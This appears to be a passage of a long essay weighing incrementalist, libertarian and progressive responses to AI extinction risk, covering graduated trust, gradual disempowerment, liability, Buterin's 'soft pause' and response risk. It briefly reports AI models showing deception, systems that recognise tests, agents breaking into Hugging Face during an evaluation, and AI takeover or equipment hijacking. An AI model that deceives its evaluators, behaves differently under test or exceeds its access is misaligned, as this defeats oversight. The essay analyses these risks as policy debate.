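Popper's engineer learns by comparing results with expectations, and after human extinction nobody could make the comparison. Small steps do not remove this problem. A laboratory might build a series of slightly more capable systems, finding and fixing minor faults in each. The next system might then cross an unknown threshold and do fatal harm before anyone could intervene, even if it were no bigger an advance than the earlier ones.

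How well institutions can protect humanity by learning from failures depends on how many survivable failures come before a fatal one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that institutions need ten serious failures to learn how to control a technology. If each failure has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, we have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, but if each has a 20% chance, that falls to about 11%.

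Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of warnings before AI systems become dangerous. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control over something important. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also support this view, though they take the danger seriously. They point out that most routes to extinction have several stages: an initial failure, its spread, a failure to intervene, and a failure to recover. Each stage needs its own evidence, and blocking an essential one closes that route. Engineers can test some ways of blocking a stage without putting the world at risk. But Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that different routes may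 share the same weaknesses.

Graduated trust works only if a system behaves in important settings as it did in minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address partly by examining a model's internals. However, if a system can recognise a test, passing many tests is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted. The incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation supports both sides. It was a warning that everyone survived, as gradualists would expect, but the harm came before deployment, while Narayanan and Kapoor locate most of the risk in deployment itself.

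They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers had seven years, and their measurements did not increase the danger, whereas AI research often creates the more capable systems whose safety is in doubt. The incrementalist's best answer is probably to proceed by trial and error where failure is survivable, but to accept an exception for the few steps where it may not be and forbid those in advance.

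### Institutions that fall behind

Corrections also have to be made in time, and Clarke and Whittlestone describe how governments fall behind. Developers know more about a new technology than regulators do, and can pay more to hire the people who could regulate it well. Interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them. The industry may also move on to a new system before a legislature has understood the current one.

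AI could widen this gap by speeding up its own development, because legislatures would not speed up with it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, though no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the evaluation group METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

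Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do and C_control is people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula helps organise the question but can't be used to calculate the gap. The gap widens if AI capabilities grow faster than control, but this does not prove that control has failed, since safeguards may have started with more capacity than they needed.

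Incrementalists reply that what matters is how quickly people put AI to use. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, from November 2026, contrasts OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts with a bank that still has no chatbot able to sort out a funds transfer. Ordinary businesses are adopting AI slowly enough for bank and hospital regulators to keep up. Existing institutions have also sometimes acted quickly, as governments did with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This reply is fairly strong for jobs and medical devices, but weak for cyberattacks and biological weapons because of Kapoor and Narayanan's concession about attackers.

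The argument is also weak for research inside AI laboratories, which does not have to wait for customers to adopt new technology. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves itself would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and generally opposes broad restrictions, wants laws to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. Narayanan's proposal to regulate closed loops is very similar. Such a rule would be precautionary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own definition, but it would apply to the people who create the risk, and a legislature could pass it through its normal process.

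Gradual change would also have to start early. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists to build the capacity to govern it, because doing so takes years.

### Small steps that add up

Gradual change may itself be dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. False content might erode trust in the news, surveillance might erode trust in government, and frequent cyberattacks might strain banks and power grids. None of these would end civilisation on its own, but each makes the others harder to deal with. Eventually, a modest shock that a healthy society would have absorbed could spread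 from one system to the next.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs neither a final shock nor an attacker:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and easier to scale. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to those that do not.
2. People earn less and have less to spend, so the economy responds less to what they want.
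3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' work, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement.
5. People eventually lose the means to reverse the process. They may live comfortably for a time, but AI could also outbid them for land and energy until they cannot meet basic needs.

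Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for more than a century. If that share fell by one percentage point a year, it would halve in 30 years, though no single year would look like a catastrophe and output might grow quickly throughout.

This is a serious problem for Lindblom in particular. His watchdogs can correct policy because they can strike, boycott and vote, and because governments and firms need them. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing that leverage. People might notice the harm and correctly identify its cause, but still be unable to do anything about it.

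Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the concern. They write that their focus on inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, although hers relies more on hostile actors such as cyberattackers. They think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They expect people to move into work that AI does not yet do, including supervising AI, and they want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets in the meantime. The figures available in May 2026 were consistent with this view. US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But the figures would look much the same at the very beginning of gradual disempowerment, so they don't show which view is right.

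An incrementalist could respond by measuring the total change as well as each step. A legislature might pass a law now that would trigger new taxes or limits on automation if labour's share of income fell below a certain level. This would make slow losses visible, but voters would have to get the law passed while governments still depended on them. A sharp break would not obviously do better. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and a country that abandoned AI on its own would still have to compete with countries that had not.

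## Libertarian arguments

Libertarians share Popper's trust in trial and error, but they want many more trials and far less official supervision. They usually favour stability in the law and disruption in markets and technology. They want general rules about property, contracts and injuries to stay much the same for generations, while the firms and technologies operating under them constantly rise and fail.

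Libertarians think this combination is safe because most failures are small and everyone else can learn from them. They disagree among themselves about technologies whose first serious failure could harm people worldwide.

### Slow rules and fast change

Virginia Postrel, in *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998), contrasts "stasis", in which a society changes only with some central authority's permission, with "dynamism", in which enterprise under predictable rules leads to unpredictable progress. The labels can mislead, because a dynamist also wants something to stay put. In Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, Postrel writes that good rules "change slowly" and work predictably. She compares them to the laws of chemistry, which let simple atoms form complex molecules but do not dictate which ones. She gives five marks of such rules:

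- They let people act on what they themselves know.
- They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways.
- They allow commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable.
- They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
- They provide a framework in which people can create competing sets of more specific rules.

Postrel wants the basic rules to be general because no authority knows enough to write good detailed ones. One of her examples is Habitat, an online world that programmers built in 1985 for Commodore 64 computers. A few players noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while a pawn machine elsewhere bought them for 100. They spent hours buying and reselling dolls, then did the same with crystal balls that cost 18,000 tokens and resold for 30,000. Habitat's money supply grew fivefold overnight. The programmers had written every rule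 themselves but did not foresee this. However, the story is also a reason to doubt inventors, who are no better at foreseeing what people will do with their creations and, unlike Habitat's programmers, often can't change the rules afterwards.

The fifth mark is the most relevant to shared dangers. In the 1970s, overfishing at Alanya in Turkey threatened fish stocks and led to sometimes violent conflicts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that the local fishing cooperative experimented for more than a decade before settling on a rota that gave each boat two turns a year at each site. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the boat that was due there, so the fishers could largely enforce the rota themselves. National law merely allowed such arrangements. This is good evidence that people can manage a shared resource without a central plan. However, Alanya's fishers could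 see the damage, were harmed by it themselves and had time to experiment. People exposed to an engineered virus from another continent might have none of these advantages.

### Wildavsky on resilience

Libertarians often turn to Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) to explain why the failure of some parts of a society might protect the whole. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) describes the book's "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a society stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. Wildavsky therefore criticised governments that rescue large firms. He thought a system loses its ability to adapt to new dangers if nothing in it is allowed to fail.

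Wildavsky contrasted resilience, the strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, with anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain that anticipation requires regulators to know what the harm would be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and energy, that people can use to deal with a problem nobody predicted. According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Without both kinds of knowledge, he thought prevention might do more harm than good.

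Wildavsky had made the same case in a letter days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), he argued that the steam engine could never have met a demand for proof that nothing would go wrong. He also feared that guarding against every conceivable danger would cost so much that small producers would give up, leaving a few large organisations that would tend to make the same mistake at the same time. He wanted a variety of energy sources, and said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. He would also guard in advance against the most likely or most serious dangers, so he was less hostile to precaution than some of his admirers.

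### Wealth as a source of safety

Wildavsky thought wealth was the most useful general resource. His *Richer is Safer* (1980) observed that from 1870 to 1970, almost every increase in wealth came with greater safety from accidents and disease. The 1981 version adds that in the United Kingdom, people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. If wealth saves lives, an expensive safety rule also causes deaths by making people poorer. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by CEI, a free-market institute, therefore argues that a regulation must at least prevent more deaths than it causes.

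In Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Walter Olson argues that a rule costing $50m for each life it saves would probably cause more deaths than it prevents, though nobody could identify the people who died because of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a society loses one life for every $20m of income it gives up, a rule that costs $500m and saves ten lives would lead to 25 other deaths.

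Wealth and safety are linked, but it is less clear how much of the link is causal. Illness also makes people poor, and governments produced part of the improvement in safety by acting in advance, a point Short makes about public health monitoring. Typhoid, for example, killed about 27 in every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century and almost none by 1950, in large part because cities treated their drinking water. Death rates also cannot show whether the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is rising. A richer society can afford both better defences and more dangerous research, and economists have built growth models to study which effect is larger.

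Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice also requires the parts to fail independently, as Short stresses. If 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and accidents stay local, there will be about one accident a year, and the other 99 laboratories can learn from it. If any accident would start a global pandemic, the chance of a pandemic in any given year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Adding laboratories therefore helps society learn when accidents stay local, but makes disaster more likely when they can spread. The argument from resilience works well for bankruptcies, faulty products and most industrial accidents, but not for the small group of technologies in which one failure can bring down the whole system.

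### Thierer and the burden of proof

Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) builds on these ideas to argue that people should be free to experiment by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should bear the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, by contrast, developers may not release an invention until they show that it is harmless. Thierer argues that a government preoccupied with worst-case outcomes will also prevent the best ones, and that people usually adapt to new technologies through new habits and norms.

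Thierer allows exceptions for harms that are highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives restrictions on uranium and bazookas as examples. Extinction caused by AI would be physical, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether it is probable or near. If all five conditions must hold, a 5% chance of extinction would not justify a restriction, even though the expected death toll among the eight billion people now alive would be 400 million. Thierer also wants regulators to weigh costs against benefits in each case, which would give such a risk enormous weight. He needs to say which test takes priority, because the two are most likely to conflict over extreme risks.

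In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer opposes mass surveillance, a global AI regulator and bans on AI development. He expects bans to fail because states will not give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing. He also thinks global controls could create new existential risks by provoking hostility between countries or blocking inventions that would protect people. Instead, he recommends constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, supported by "soft law" (informal norms and agreements). He accepts that international agreements can help with some malicious uses of AI, and that precaution may be necessary for pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. Elsewhere he has written that genuine existential threats will still need binding law, so part of his disagreement with advocates of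 stricter rules is over which threats are genuine.

### When innovation changes the rules

Postrel's scheme only works if the rules stay stable long enough for people to build on them. David Manheim, who is broadly sympathetic to her outlook, argues that rapid technological change can destroy this stability even if no law changes. People cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other again under conditions they understand. A new technology can change what each side gains by cheating, and an arrangement that used to work may then collapse.

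Suppose two firms have a safety agreement that no court can enforce. Each firm gains 1 unit a year while the agreement lasts, and either could gain 8 at once by breaking it, which would end it for good. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new invention will make the agreement worthless, keeping it is worth 1/0.05 = 20 units on average, so both firms have good reason to keep it. If the chance is 20%, keeping it is worth only 5, so both have reason to break it, even though the law is the same.

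Manheim thinks societies should move about two thirds of the way from stasis to dynamism. He would welcome faster construction of housing and energy supplies, because their effects are fairly predictable. AI and bioengineering worry him more because they could change many parts of life at once. Cars did this on a smaller scale. They changed transport, but also courtship, because young couples could get away from watchful neighbours.

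Contract law survived both the railway and the internet, as a dynamist could point out, but people also need specific rules suited to the new conditions, and these take time to develop. Alanya's fishers took more than a decade to agree on a rota, even though they knew fishing very well. If AI changes the conditions every few months, local experiments may be out of date before anyone has learned from them.

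### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, has tried to adapt this tradition to inventions that favour attackers. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) develops an idea he had introduced about a year earlier. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, without giving more power to central authorities.

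| Kind of defence | Technologies to speed up |
|---|---|
| Biological | Air filtering, wastewater monitoring, portable virus tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Secure hardware, software with mathematical proofs of correctness, proofs that reveal no private data |
| Information | Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add context to posts; prediction markets |
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries, which make communities less dependent on central supplies |

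Buterin imagines a dangerous virus appearing in 2042. Widespread air filtering slows it down, and about 60% of people wear masks when a device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others and filtering reduces this to 1.5, the outbreak still grows. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent 60% of the infections they would otherwise cause, the figure falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks without anyone having to compel the other 40%.

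He gives two reasons for decentralising defence. The first is that central authorities can themselves be dangerous. He points out that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The second is that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he expects general conflict to end in rule by the strongest, or by someone who poses as a protector and never gives up power. Better defences would so reduce both the risk of catastrophe and the demand for a strong state.

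The approach could fail if defenses come too late. Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours covered a worst case in which one actor discovers a sudden improvement, uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over before rivals can respond. Air filters and secure software would help against such an actor only if people had already installed them.

### How Buterin came to accept a possible pause

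Buterin's first essay had no specific plan for slowing dangerous AI. In January 2025 he wrote that the most compelling criticism came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that speeding up defences might be enough if superintelligence were 50 years away, but not if it were about six. He responded with two measures.

The first was legal liability, which he preferred to rules with fixed technical thresholds because such rules quickly become outdated. For example, a 2024 California bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6m.

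The second was a "soft pause", which he said he would support if convinced that liability was not enough. It would reduce the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one design, industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would cover every device or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

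This was a considerable change for someone so wary of central control. Because all three bodies would have to sign, any one of them could shut down the world's industrial AI by refusing. The power would be much narrower than the policing Bostrom describes, since the three bodies could stop machines but could not watch or arrest anyone. Buterin called both measures stopgaps. He expected that a laptop would probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so the pause would only give people time to build defences.

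### Making people pay for harm to others

Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but pays little attention to who gets the benefits and who suffers the harms. This should trouble libertarians in particular, because a laboratory that endangers a city imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, unlike mountaineers, who are exercising a liberty when they risk their own lives.

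Liability appeals to many libertarians because courts can apply general rules after harm occurs, without requiring anyone to get permission first. They disagree about how far it should go. Buterin would hold the users of AI liable first, because they decide what it does, and then the firms that offer or develop it, because users may be too poor to pay. He also suggests making owners of equipment, such as computers, liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to improve security.

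Wildavsky was more cautious. He approved of courts that punished negligence, but he criticised the spread of strict liability, which can make a defendant owe damages without being at fault. He thought it made doctors order unnecessary tests and firms withhold useful products, so that liability became another form of anticipation. Short argues in response that the older law was often callous, and that even the modern law has failed to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to appear.

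Compulsory insurance could ensure that someone can pay, and it would make risky projects more expensive. But insurers need to estimate the odds. Short cites the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can calculate and insure against, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Superintelligence is clearly a case of uncertainty. Insurers also couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction, so a firm that expects to pay only for actual damage has little financial reason to worry about extinction. Liability is better suited to serious but survivable harms. It also does little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

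### Thiel's fear of a world state

Dangers that cross borders divide libertarians most sharply, because they seem to require an authority above the state. Manheim notes that after 1945 the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, otherwise a libertarian, saw world government as the only way to survive nuclear weapons. Huemer reluctantly accepts intrusive monitoring for similar reasons, while Caplan wants to keep many independent countries.

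Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, told Conversations with Tyler in 2024 that he was "still mostly a libertarian". He considers a world state built to prevent catastrophes more dangerous than the catastrophes themselves. The interviewer Peter Robinson summarised his view using two monsters from Greek myth, saying that everyone fears Scylla, which stands for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but too few people fear Charybdis, which stands for a single world government. Thiel associates such a government with the Antichrist. He also argues that stagnation leads to conflict, because without growth people fight over a fixed pool of resources. He would accept more risk from AI because he sees it as the only likely source of much growth in the near future.

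Caplan's reasoning about a tyranny with no free neighbours supports part of this, but Thiel gives less reason to think that a world state is likely or would be worse than extinction. His account of his opponents' views is also unreliable. The person who shared *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* on a forum warned that Thiel had grossly misquoted Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world.

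In that speech, Thiel blamed stagnation partly on scientists who had become afraid of their own work. Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, replied in Vox with *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*. He writes that he doesn't usually find technologists too fearful, and that people in his field try to speed up some work, including vaccine production, low-carbon steel and AI safety research. But he also wants safety tests for high-risk AI, stricter rules for biological laboratories and international agreements, because he doesn't think markets and individual effort are enough on their own. Thiel bought a 193-acre plot in New Zealand as a possible refuge, and Belfield writes that a local man told a friend of his that the neighbours would go there for food and water if anything went wrong.

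Belfield's article does not fully support its title. Buterin's plan has much in common with Belfield's, and Buterin distrusts central power about as much as many libertarians do. But Buterin, like Belfield, turns to international bodies for the most dangerous kind of AI, which supports Belfield's view that voluntary action is not enough.

Belfield's examples suggest a reply to Thiel's fear of a world state, though he does not address it directly. The Paris agreement on climate change and the nuclear arms treaties bind governments that remain independent and can withdraw, as the United States did under Donald Trump. The right to leave preserves the free neighbours that Caplan considers essential, but it also means the treaties protect the world only while the most dangerous states choose to stay.

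## Progressive arguments

Progressives fear the state less than libertarians do. They worry more about companies and armed forces that gain money or power from a dangerous technology while everyone else bears the risk. Progressives disagree among themselves about how much would have to change. Reformers want a stronger regulatory state within the present political and economic order. Radicals think this order itself keeps producing the danger, so new rules will fail until ordinary people have more power over those who build the technology.

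### Reform within the present order

Nicholas Grossman (2026) makes a reformer's case in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*. He thinks existential risk deserves some attention. But he argues that societies already have proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that talk of an apocalypse is a useful distraction for people who oppose those methods. Many of the harms he describes came from people trusting AI too much. The US military relied on it too heavily when choosing targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. The insurer UnitedHealth allegedly used a model with a very high error rate to deny claims.

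A ban on superintelligence would have prevented neither. A law that held a named officer or doctor responsible for each decision might have helped, and legislatures know how to write such laws. Reformers have less to offer against a danger that has never occurred, because much existing safety law, in aviation and medicine for example, grew out of accidents that society survived.

### The structural argument

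The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, blames the pressures on AI companies more than the intentions of the people who run them. His argument has four steps:

1. Competition rewards speed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", adjusted how much risk it would accept, and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over staff opposition. Employees had called Bard "a pathological liar" in internal discussions.
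2. A few owners make the decisions and collect the gains. Microsoft invested $13bn in OpenAI, and its own market value rose by nearly $1tn in the year after ChatGPT came out.
3. The costs fall on people without a say. In the few polls that asked, strong majorities in the United States and Britain did not want AI at or above the human level.
4. The winners influence the rules. Lovely cites an estimate of $94m for AI lobbying in the United States in the first quarter of 2023. At that rate, a year of lobbying would cost more than two and a half times the $144m that went to AI safety start-ups and charities in 2022. (American disclosure forms don't divide spending by topic, so the $94m probably includes lobbying on other matters.)

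The third step holds even if no one is reckless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system six months early would earn a firm $10bn and add a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world $5tn. The expected cost to the world is $50bn, five times the gain. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so if it is worth $100bn, its expected loss is only $1bn and early release is still profitable. Liability cannot make the firm bear the full cost, because no court could collect $5tn from it. This is a good reason to require advance permission for the riskiest systems.

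OpenAI tried to escape these pressures by giving control of the company to a nonprofit board with a legal duty to humanity, not to investors. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to all the staff, and most of them threatened to accept. Employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86bn. Altman was back within a week, and most of the board members who had fired him were gone. According to later reporting, they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of an immediate safety concern. Still, the board could not enforce its decision, even though it had the formal power to overrule investors.

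The fourth step is weaker than the others. Lovely reports that Microsoft lobbied to keep systems like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI law and failed. He also quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who points out that facial recognition looked inevitable in 2018 and that many places have since banned it. Companies clearly influence the rules, but they don't always get the ones they want. The first step has gained support since 2024. Grossman notes that leaders of AI companies called for a collective slowdown in September 2026, as one would expect if they wanted to slow down but were afraid to do it alone.

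Lovely's conclusion has become more drastic. Introducing his 2026 book, *Obsolete*, he writes that he had looked for moderate proposals, such as building a "pause button", partly to avoid being dismissed as naive. He now thinks that only stopping the attempt to replace human labour would adequately avoid the dangers. He argues that making AI do what its developers want would not be enough, because unregulated competitors will do only as much of that work as helps them compete, and governments will use fear of foreign rivals to justify hurrying. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, likewise treats the industry's concentrated power as the main obstacle to managing the risks. Lovely's diagnosis is more radical than his remedy requires, since a legislature could stop attempts to replace human labour by ordinary statute, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

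### Kemp's "Goliaths"

Luke Kemp traces the same pattern back 5,000 years in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He avoids the word "civilisation", which he considers propaganda, and writes instead of "Goliaths". On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he defined a Goliath as a collection of dominance hierarchies, meaning rankings that people enforce by violence, such as master over slave or ruler over subject. He thinks three conditions allow them to form:

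- Lootable resources are goods that people can easily see, steal and store. Grain is the main example. Farming began in Papua New Guinea at about the same time as in Egypt, but its bananas, yams and taro did not keep, and no state arose there.
- Monopolisable weapons give a small group an advantage over everyone else. Bronze swords and axes did this in the Near East.
- Caged land is territory that people cannot easily leave, so rulers have less need to bargain with them.

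The parallel with AI is fairly close. A few companies own most of the computing power, advanced AI could become a weapon that only its owners control, and nobody can move out of the world economy. In Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp also attributes the gravest risks, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, to a small number of secretive, wealthy groups rather than to humanity as a whole. He calls these groups "agents of doom".

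Kemp's historical evidence includes a dataset of the lifespans of 300 states over five millennia. The main pattern, as Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, is that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then stays high. Kemp argues that this is because wealth and power concentrate over time and make societies fragile. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also fit others, such as exhausted soil, mounting debts or stronger neighbours. A state can also end without collapsing, if another state absorbs it. And almost none of these states could have destroyed the world, so their lifespans provide little evidence about how inequality affects the handling of dangerous inventions.

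Kemp's individual cases are more useful to radicals. Teotihuacan, an ancient city in Mexico, began as a fairly autocratic state with large-scale human sacrifice. Then there seems to have been an internal revolt, after which archaeologists find no sign of rulers and houses of surprisingly similar size. If that reading is right, a sharp political break produced a more equal city that still functioned. Kemp cautions that the city left no written account, so the reasons for the revolt are hard to establish.

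Kemp would cap personal wealth at $10m and use his public ledger to end tax evasion, according to Mongabay. He now favours more democracy, but he told The Great Simplification that he once half-believed an elected dictator might be the way to deal with problems like climate change, and that researching the book changed his mind. Resilience's *'Goliath's Curse'* (2026), a generally sympathetic review, criticises him for not identifying the path the world needs to take. That criticism seems fair about technology. A wealth cap would break up personal fortunes, but an AI company owned by pension funds and millions of small shareholders could race just as fast.

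Donald reports in *Collapse for the 99%* that Kemp also finds that collapse has historically benefited most people. This does not necessarily favour letting the present order fall. A farmer who outlived an ancient empire could go on farming, but today's states hold nuclear weapons, and most people depend on distant supplies of food, power and medicine.

### The Soviet Union as a test

The Soviet Union had no private industry and handled dangerous technology no better than capitalist countries did, which is evidence against the view that private profit is the root of the problem. It built up about 40,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s, more than the United States ever had, and ran a secret biological weapons programme. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium complex in the Urals, forcing thousands of people from their homes. The government did not publicly admit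 the accident until 1989.

The four steps of the structural argument nevertheless describe Mayak quite well. The Soviet Union was racing a rival state. A small group made the decisions, nearby villagers bore the risk without a vote, and the officials responsible for production faced no independent regulator. So capitalism is not the only system that can produce the danger. Public ownership of AI companies would not be enough if a government then raced other governments in secret.

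Kemp can easily accept this, because by his definition the Soviet Union was a Goliath too. Lovely's essay ends by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". That is too narrow as a general account of technological risk, but it may explain much of the speed of AI development. Companies run the leading American AI laboratories, and they can concentrate on profit, whereas governments also have to consider stability and popular support.

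A different problem for Kemp's broader version is that the United States, Britain and France all built nuclear weapons as democracies. He can answer, largely correctly, that voters had almost no part in those decisions. But if every dangerous project in a democracy is blamed on too little democracy, no historical case could count against the theory. A better test would compare projects that the public could really influence with projects it could not.

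### Response risk

Progressives have their own argument against some radical measures, which is that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe may itself do great harm. Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this danger "response risk" in *Democratising Risk*. Climate scientists already treat responses as a source of risk, alongside hazards and people's exposure to them. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers on existential risk have neglected response risk, although fear of extinction could justify almost anything.

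Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments react to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions underpinned much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The nuclear threat led the country to give one person, the president, the power to launch an attack that could kill many millions of people. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and countries whose constitutions grant more emergency powers may differ in other ways, but it does not support the idea that emergency powers save lives.

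Worldwide surveillance would make people less safe if it raised the risk of permanent tyranny more than it lowered the risk of catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp distrust attempts to calculate this balance because nobody knows the probabilities. But their objection applies equally to the claim that surveillance would make the world safer.

They think Bostrom's plan for surveillance and preventive policing is especially vulnerable to this danger, because the organisations that would run it, such as powerful states, military contractors and huge technology firms, are often the ones that create the hazards. They also object to the choice he offers. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even for a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly, so he has to rule out a permanent halt from the start, which leaves only dangerous inventions and the policing needed to contain them.

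Cremer and Kemp would take bans and moratoriums more seriously. Differential technological development requires people to predict which inventions will be dangerous years before they exist, then speed up some and slow down others worldwide. A plain ban may be easier. That is plausible for a technology that needs large, visible facilities, but less so for one that a small laboratory can develop unseen. Enforcing a ban also carries response risks, and Cremer and Kemp say much less about these than about the risks of surveillance.

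Their main safeguard is democracy. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposed measures, and wider public approval before governments act. People who might die in a catastrophe have a strong reason to prevent it, and Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies avert famines and are less likely to go to war. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policies. But many critics believe the public has been too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Kemp himself says that people who feel threatened become more willing to accept strongmen and blame minorities, so a public vote held just after a disaster might approve the powers he fears.

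The same test raises a problem for Kemp's public ledger. A record of every transaction would expose tax evaders, but it would also let any future government see who had donated to the opposition or bought a banned book. A ledger limited to large fortunes and companies would avoid most of this danger while still revealing most of the concentrated wealth.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many progressives also appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in two forms. In the weak form, scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Governments endorsed a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which refers to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, the one Thierer opposes, requires developers to first show that a technology is safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists,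 lawyers and environmentalists wrote, comes close to this by placing the burden of proof on an activity's proponents.

The strong form of the precautionary principle appeals most to ecological progressives. Zimmer's *A New Political Compass* describes a growing split on the left between people who look to technology for solutions and people who want to restore ecological balance. The second group sees the living world as a complex system that may break down suddenly if people push it past a threshold, which may be impossible to identify in advance. If they are right, proof of harm could come too late to prevent the breakdown.

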